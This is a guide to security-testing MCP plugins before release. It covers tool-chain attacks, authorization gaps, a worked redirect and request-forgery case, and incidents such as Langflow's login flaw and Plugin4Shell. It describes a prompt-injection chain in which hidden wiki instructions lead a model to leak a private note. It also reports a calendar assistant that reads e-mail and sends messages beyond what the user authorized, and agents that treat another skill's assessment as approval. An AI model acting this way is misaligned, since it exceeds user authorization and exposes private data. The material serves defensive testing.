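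A related problem arises when an effect has several requirements. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves that two agents can reach a forbidden capability together even if neither can reach it alone. Leaking a private file, for example, requires both the file's contents and a way to send them out. An ordinary graph with an arrow from each requirement to the leak wrongly represents either one as sufficient. SCAN-MCP's path search can make the opposite error and miss a real chain. If the last tool needs results from two unlinked tools, no single path includes all three, so the search may not find the chain.

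Schneider and colleagues compare the tools' written security policies before a session starts instead of searching for attacks. In its default mode, their system blocked 79.2% of pairs and 95.5% of triples drawn from 16 sample policies. This approach can stop unknown attack chains, but it also blocks many combinations that nobody has shown to be exploitable.

### Authorization that one tool assumes another has checked

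Suppose an order plugin checks that an order belongs to the caller and then returns its number. A refund plugin accepts any order number because its developer assumes the number came from the order plugin. The two-identity test described earlier can reveal the missing check if Ben sends Ana's order number straight to the refund plugin. This test skips the first call, whereas the script attack needs both.

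The same assumption can extend to outside services. Huang and colleagues found servers that reuse one caller's authorization for others, including some that connect to the messaging service Slack. Slack receives valid credentials, which don't show who asked for the message. It depends on the MCP server to check the caller, but the server may be written on the assumption that the host has already done so.

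Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires a server to reject access tokens issued for other services and forbids it from passing a client's token on to another service. A tester can check the first rule by presenting a token meant for a different server, and the second by connecting the server to a test version of the outside service and seeing which token arrives. These rules establish which server a token is for, but not whether the user agreed to a particular series of actions.

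*Runtime Authorization Consistency Checking for MCP-based Agentic Workflows* (Zhang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where a user asks an assistant to find a free time in a calendar without reading e-mail or contacting anyone. The assistant finds a time, searches related e-mails for context, notices a conflict and sends a message to reschedule. It has standing permission to use all of these tools, so each call passes its own check, but the sequence goes beyond what the user authorized.

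Their own system compares each new call with the user's original permission and the calls already accepted. They tested it on 1,248 sequences, 1,008 of which should have been blocked. It missed none of these, while the best simpler method, which also used the call history, missed 509. They designed both the system and the test sequences, so its result on plans written separately by language models is more informative. On those plans, it caught 92.8% of the sequences that should have been blocked, compared with 68.8% for the best alternative.

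An agent can also mistake another skill's assessment of a risky action for permission to carry it out. Xie and colleagues asked agents to decide on risky requests, sometimes after another skill had given an assessment that was explicitly not an approval. The agents approved 15.7% of the requests when the context was unrelated and 34.0% after such an assessment. Kimi-K2's approval rate rose from 47.3% to 88.4%, but GPT-5.4 became slightly more cautious. A plugin that carries out risky actions should therefore verify approval independently of the model.

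## Deciding whether a plugin may be deployed

A developer or operator has to decide from these test results whether the plugin may run with real credentials. Some alerts will be wrong, and some tools will not have been tested. It helps to agree beforehand which results stop a release, because under deadline pressure almost any alert can seem unimportant.

### A release procedure

1. State the plugin's intended powers.
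2. Run static checks on every change to the code.
3. Build the plugin once and test that exact build in staging, a private copy of the real environment.
4. Test the tool chains most likely to do harm.
5. Triage the alerts by trying to confirm each one and recording a decision with its reason.
6. Fix the confirmed vulnerabilities.
7. Rerun both the functional and the security tests on the new build, then deploy that build.

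Suppose a company wants to offer a notes server to all its staff. Its `read_note(name)` tool uses the containment check described earlier, `save_note(name, text)` writes a plain text file, and `import_page(url)` fetches a page from the company wiki and saves it as a note. The developers write down four limits before anyone runs a test:

- `read_note` and `save_note` may open only files in the caller's own folder.
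- `import_page` may contact only the wiki.
- Text from a note may go only to the note's owner.
- No tool may run commands.

The static checks raise four alerts. The tester installs the build in staging, which uses the same account, file permissions and network rules as the real server. Staging also contains invented notes for two employees, marker files outside their folders, and a harmless internal web service whose only page holds a marker. The functional tests pass, the path attacks fail, and neither employee can read the other's notes.

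But `import_page` fails a security test. The wiki has an open redirect, a link that forwards visitors to whatever address it contains. The handler checks that the first address is on the wiki, then follows the redirect without checking the new address. The tester uses the redirect to reach the internal service, and the marker appears in a saved note.

The three tools make six ordered pairs, and the most worrying is `read_note` followed by `import_page`. Hidden instructions in a wiki page could lead the model to read a private note and put the note's text into a redirect link to an outside server. The tester makes both calls directly, and the note's marker arrives at a server the tester controls.

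| Alert | Result of testing | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| `name` reaches `open` in `read_note` | Every path attack failed, and the code compares fully resolved paths | Dismiss, with the reason on record |
| `read_note` checks a path and opens it in two steps | No tool can create a link in the folder, so a caller can't exploit the gap | Release, but reopen the alert if a tool gains this ability |
| `url` reaches a web request in `import_page` | A redirect reached the internal service | Block the release |
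| A maintenance script builds a shell command from its argument | The package doesn't include the script | Fix later |

The quickest fix is to refuse all redirects. This stops both attacks, but it also breaks links to wiki pages that have moved. The developers then write a version that checks every address in the redirect chain.

| Test | Checks only the first address | Refuses all redirects | Checks every address |
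|---|---|---|---|
| Functional: an ordinary wiki page | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Functional: a wiki page that has moved | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Security: the internal service, requested directly | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Security: a redirect to the internal service | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Security: a redirect that carries a private note to an outside server | Fail | Pass | Pass |

Only the last version tested may be deployed. The tester records the build's hash, a fingerprint computed from its contents, so the operator can check that the deployed files are the ones that passed.

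### What stops a release

A confirmed vulnerability should stop a release if its effect breaks one of the stated limits. The developers can fix it or remove the affected tool. For a minor flaw, such as one that lets a caller add a misleading line to a log, a named person might accept the risk until a fixed date. A failed functional test should also stop the release, since someone will be tempted to undo a security fix that breaks the tool.

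An unconfirmed alert justifies an investigation, and how long the release should wait depends on what the alert describes. If an attacker's input could plausibly reach a shell command, the release should wait at least until someone has tried the attack. A suspicious pattern with no route from an attacker's input isn't a good reason to delay the release.

Sometimes the tester can't try the exploit behind an alert, for example because the tool needs an account with an outside service. The alert is then neither confirmed nor dismissed. The operator can still release the plugin with that tool disabled, or give the tool a credential that can do little damage. The operator has the same two options for a privileged tool that never returned a successful result in staging, even if it raised no alerts.

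### One request-forgery flaw in five organizations

Five organizations have fixed flaws like the one in `import_page`. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, names Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang. Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent researcher, reported all five flaws. Each affected server built a web request from an address or path it received, without checking where the request would end up.

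Google's case has the best public record. The flaw was in MCP Toolbox for Databases, which connects agents to databases and other data sources. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-14540 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, the toolbox sanitized user-controlled parameters but didn't limit redirects or check the IP address it was about to contact. An attacker could therefore craft a path that triggered a redirect on a legitimate site and sent the toolbox to an internal one. Google rated the flaw's severity 8.0 out of 10.

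Stanciuc reports that the repair added lists of allowed and blocked address ranges. The repair also guards against DNS rebinding, in which an attacker changes the IP address behind a domain name after the program has checked it.

A static analyzer that treats any sanitizer as sufficient would probably have missed this flaw. A rule that flags web clients with no redirect policy would have found it, but would also have flagged many harmless clients. The most direct test is the one from the notes server, in which a site the tester controls redirects the plugin to an internal service with a marker. In June, Mohiuddin had already proposed a test with a redirect to a restricted address, in draft guidance that appears under the name Syed (2026, *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems*).

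Only Mohiuddin reports JPMorgan's flaw. The bank's documentation server had two tools that fetched content. One accepted only approved domains, but the other fetched any address the caller supplied. The bank had adapted the server from an Amazon project that never fetched addresses supplied by callers, so testing the original would not have found the problem. A tester has to attack each tool separately and repeat the tests after a team adapts someone else's code.

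In May, Mohiuddin predicted that teams that shared no code would make this mistake if the problem was structural. The five repairs support that prediction. They don't show how common the flaw is, because Mohiuddin was looking for it and Stanciuc doesn't report how many servers turned out to be sound.

### Langflow's incomplete repair

Langflow is an open-source program for building AI agents, and it can offer the resulting workflows as MCP tools. Its automatic login, which was on by default, lets people start work without a password. This is convenient on a private machine but was dangerous on a network. According to IBM's *Security Bulletin* (2026) of July 2, anyone who could reach the server could obtain a token with full administrative access for 365 days, without any credentials.

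In a separate record, IBM (2026) described how an attacker could take over the server by combining that token with a function that executes submitted code. IBM recommended version 1.10.1 to fix both problems.

In late October, IBM disclosed four more flaws in Langflow, which affect every release from 1.0.0 through 1.12.8. IBM described one as "an incomplete remediation of an auto-login security control" (quoted in The Hacker News, *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers*, 2026). Trent (2026), in *MCP as the New Attack Surface*, explains that earlier fixes had shortened the token's lifetime, but anonymous callers could still obtain a session. Metasploit, a public collection of attack programs, now has a module that connects to a Langflow server without credentials and lists its tools.

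Langflow's developers made a similar mistake elsewhere. IBM's *Security Bulletin* on the authentication of MCP projects describes a function that determined which projects needed an access key. The function left out the default setting, so in some configurations the server treated callers without a key as its superuser. IBM attributes this flaw, too, to an incomplete fix.

A functional test would not have exposed the login flaw, because automatic login worked as designed. The incomplete repair would also have passed a regression test that checked only that the token no longer lasted 365 days. The tester should instead send the login request with no credentials and try to list or call a tool with whatever comes back. Since the default setting caused the problem, the test has to run on a fresh installation. It should also run with automatic login turned off, because IBM's October bulletin doesn't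 establish whether that setting protects a server.

The complete fix, version 1.13.0, turns automatic login off by default. Administrators who relied on it must prepare an account for password sign-in before upgrading, or they may lock themselves out. An operator should therefore rehearse the upgrade on a copy of the real data. Upgrading to 1.12.8, the newest release in the existing series, isn't a safe alternative, because it still has the flaws even though it came out on the same day as 1.13.0.

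### Plugin4Shell: testing one version and installing another

A plugin's test results are useless if users install different code from what was tested. Many marketplaces try to prevent this by pinning each plugin to a commit, a snapshot of its code identified by a 40-character hash. *Plugin4Shell*, published by the security company AIR in September 2026, describes how to defeat the pin in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI.

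The agents asked Git, the version-control program, for the pinned commit but never checked that they had received it. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could create a branch whose name was the commit's hash, make it the default and put different code in it. Constantin (2026) explains in *Plugin4Shell* that Git chooses the branch when a name matches both a branch and a commit. The agents then installed the attacker's code and reported it as the pinned version. Gemini CLI had a variant of this flaw that used a different branch name.

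No test of the plugin's own code could have caught this, because the fault was in the installer. To test the installer, a tester can set up a repository with such a branch, install the plugin through the agent and run this command in the installed copy:

```
git rev-parse HEAD
```

The command prints the installed commit. If it differs from the pinned commit, the installer should have stopped. An operator can run the same comparison after every real installation, but it doesn't cover libraries that the plugin downloads separately.

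AIR's headline, "millions of agents affected", overstates the practical danger, because an attacker first needs control of a plugin's repository, for instance through a stolen account. AIR also notes that a marketplace could block the hash-named branches by accepting only hosts that reject such names, which in effect means GitHub. Plugins on GitHub were therefore already safe from that variant, though not from the one in Gemini CLI. AIR sells its own plugin marketplace, so it has a commercial interest in raising alarm. The flaw is real, however, and OpenAI's list of changes for Codex 0.146.0 includes a check of plugin commits.

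Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's report with the vendors' pages in late September. Claude Code had a fix from version 2.1.179, but its release notes didn't mention it. Copilot had no reported fix, and Google was retiring Gemini CLI for most users without repairing it. The flaw had no CVE number. A company that watched only CVE records and release notes would have had no warning.

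### Limiting the harm from flaws that testing missed

Every test in this procedure can miss something, so the operator should also limit what a successful attack could achieve. A firewall rule that lets the notes server contact only the wiki would have stopped both redirect attacks, even with the original `import_page`. Running the server under an account that can open only the notes folders would limit the damage from a mistake in the path check. This would not keep one employee out of another's notes if the account can open both employees' folders, so the server still needs its own permission check.

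These limits need tests too. A convenient one is to install the unchecked version of `read_note` in staging, under the production restrictions, and request a marker outside the notes folders. The handler doesn't block such requests, so if this one fails, the operating system must have blocked it.

It also matters which code runs inside the restrictions. The program ToolHive runs each MCP server in its own container because it treats all servers as untrusted. GitLab's *CVE-2026-58196* (2026) describes a request-forgery flaw in the part of ToolHive that works out how to log in to a remote server. That part runs outside the containers. It contacted any address the remote server supplied, including internal ones, so a hostile server could bypass the isolation without breaking out of a container.

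OWASP recommends that a person confirm every action a sensitive plugin takes. This can stop an attack that the technical checks missed, provided the person sees the call's actual arguments. An employee who sees only "import a wiki page" will probably approve the call that leaks a private note.

### Official guidance and directory approval

The Secure Software Development Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers much of this procedure in general terms. Version 1.1, from 2022, lists reviewing source code and testing executable code as separate practices, and recommends that organizations record and triage what they find. It applies to all software and lets each organization set its own threshold for blocking a release.

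OWASP's plugin entry is more specific about defenses. Besides the testing advice above, it refers developers to OWASP's Application Security Verification Standard for input validation and access control. It also recommends access keys that let a plugin make its own authorization decisions instead of simply inheriting the user's. These recommendations all concern resistance to attack, whereas checking that a server exchanges valid MCP messages is a functional test.

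When a plugin directory approves a plugin, its reviewers may have confirmed only that the tools match their descriptions, or they may also have attacked the tools. Before relying on an approval, an operator should find out what the reviewers checked and which version they examined. Even a thorough review covers only that version, and Plugin4Shell shows that the installed copy may not match it.

### When to test again

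A plugin's test results can become outdated without any change to its handlers.

| Change | What it can affect | What to rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Handler code | Missing or weaker checks | Static checks, then all functional and security tests of the affected tools |
| Dependencies | New flaws or different defaults inside a library | Dynamic tests of the new build |
| Permissions, credentials or network rules | What an attacker can reach | Tests of the stated limits and of the restrictions |
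| Tool descriptions or the set of connected tools | Which calls the model makes, and which chains are possible | Chain tests and tests through the agent |
| The model | Whether it passes on a hostile value | Tests through the agent |
| The protocol version | How a server identifies callers and keeps track of their work | Tests with two identities, on every version the server supports |

Suppose the developers of the notes server later add a tool that unpacks archives. An archive can contain symbolic links, so an attacker may now be able to swap a note for a link after the server checks the path but before it opens the file. The alert that the developers set aside now describes a possible attack, even though `read_note` hasn't changed. They can catch this only if they recorded why they set the alert aside.

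The July 2026 revision of MCP also calls for new tests. It is the largest since the protocol's launch, according to SiliconANGLE's *Biggest ever MCP update brings metadata, cybersecurity enhancements* (2026). Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, lists the places where developers now have to enforce security themselves. They must check authorization on every request and tie long-running tasks to a user rather than a connection, so a tester should try to collect one employee's result from another's account. Servers can also supply interactive pages for the host to display, so the tester can save a note containing a script and check whether the script runs when another person opens the note.

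Kale also warns that a planted identifier is "a valid credential". This is true only if the server accepts the identifier as proof of who is calling. MCP's specification advises servers that authenticate callers to check that the caller is allowed to use the identifier, and a server that does so will refuse the attacker. Meiri, a researcher at the internet company Akamai, takes a more balanced view that the revision removes some older risks but leaves critical boundaries to developers.

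MCP servers often support several versions of the protocol at once, and a flaw may exist in only one of them. GitLab's *CVE-2026-9739* (2026) describes such a flaw in Google's toolbox. Its developers had added settings to control which websites could connect. But one connection method from the 2024 version of MCP still sent a header that admitted any website, so a test that used only the current version would have missed the flaw.

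An operator can retest only the plugins they know about. Trent recommends collecting the configuration files of AI applications across the company and recording each server's version and connection method. A server that answers a `tools/list` request without credentials should count as a finding in itself. Trent also advises operators to install exact versions, never "latest", so that a plugin can't change between tests.

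### Exploitable and exploited

Blocking a release for every alert would be expensive, and attackers never use most flaws. The security company VulnCheck estimates that attackers exploit about 1.4% of recorded vulnerabilities, as Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026). An unconfirmed alert is probably even less likely than a recorded vulnerability to lead to an attack.

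A simple estimate can help with the decision. Let r be the chance that an alert is real, e the chance that someone exploits the flaw before it is fixed, L the resulting loss and C the cost of delay. Waiting is worthwhile if:

*r × e × L > C*

Suppose that one alert in five is real and that a delay costs $2,000. If e is 1.4%, waiting is worthwhile only if an attack would cost more than about $714,000. If e is 30%, the threshold falls to about $33,000. All these figures except the 1.4% are invented, but they show how strongly the answer depends on e. Spending an hour trying the attack on a staging copy is cheaper than either waiting or ignoring the alert, and it often settles whether r is close to one or zero.

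The 1.4% is a poor estimate of e for a privileged plugin. It averages all kinds of software, including products that attackers can't easily reach or have no reason to attack. A plugin that accepts calls from the internet and holds a database password is a much better target. The average also leaves out exploitation that nobody noticed and flaws that never received a public record, as is usual for flaws in a company's internal plugins. And the number of vulnerabilities that attackers exploited must have roughly doubled in 2026, since the total recorded more than doubled while the exploited share stayed about the same.

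Langflow shows how far a single product can differ from the average. The Hacker News reports that by the end of October, the US cybersecurity agency CISA had listed six Langflow flaws as known to be exploited. One was the combination of automatic login and code execution, which CISA added in August, within two months of IBM's July bulletin. *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* (Arghire, 2026) reported attacks through another flaw that let strangers run code. Langflow is an extreme case, so these attacks don't give a rate for plugins in general.

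Predictions for individual flaws can also mislead. Shodan's *Vulnerability Details CVE-2026-9103* gives the automatic-login flaw an Exploit Prediction Scoring System score of 0.004, an estimated 0.4% chance of exploitation within 30 days. If that chance stayed constant, it would reach almost 5% over a year. The score also covers only the login flaw, while the attack CISA lists combines the same login endpoint with code execution and has its own CVE number. Someone who ranked flaws by their individual scores could have put off the repair that would have stopped the combined attack.
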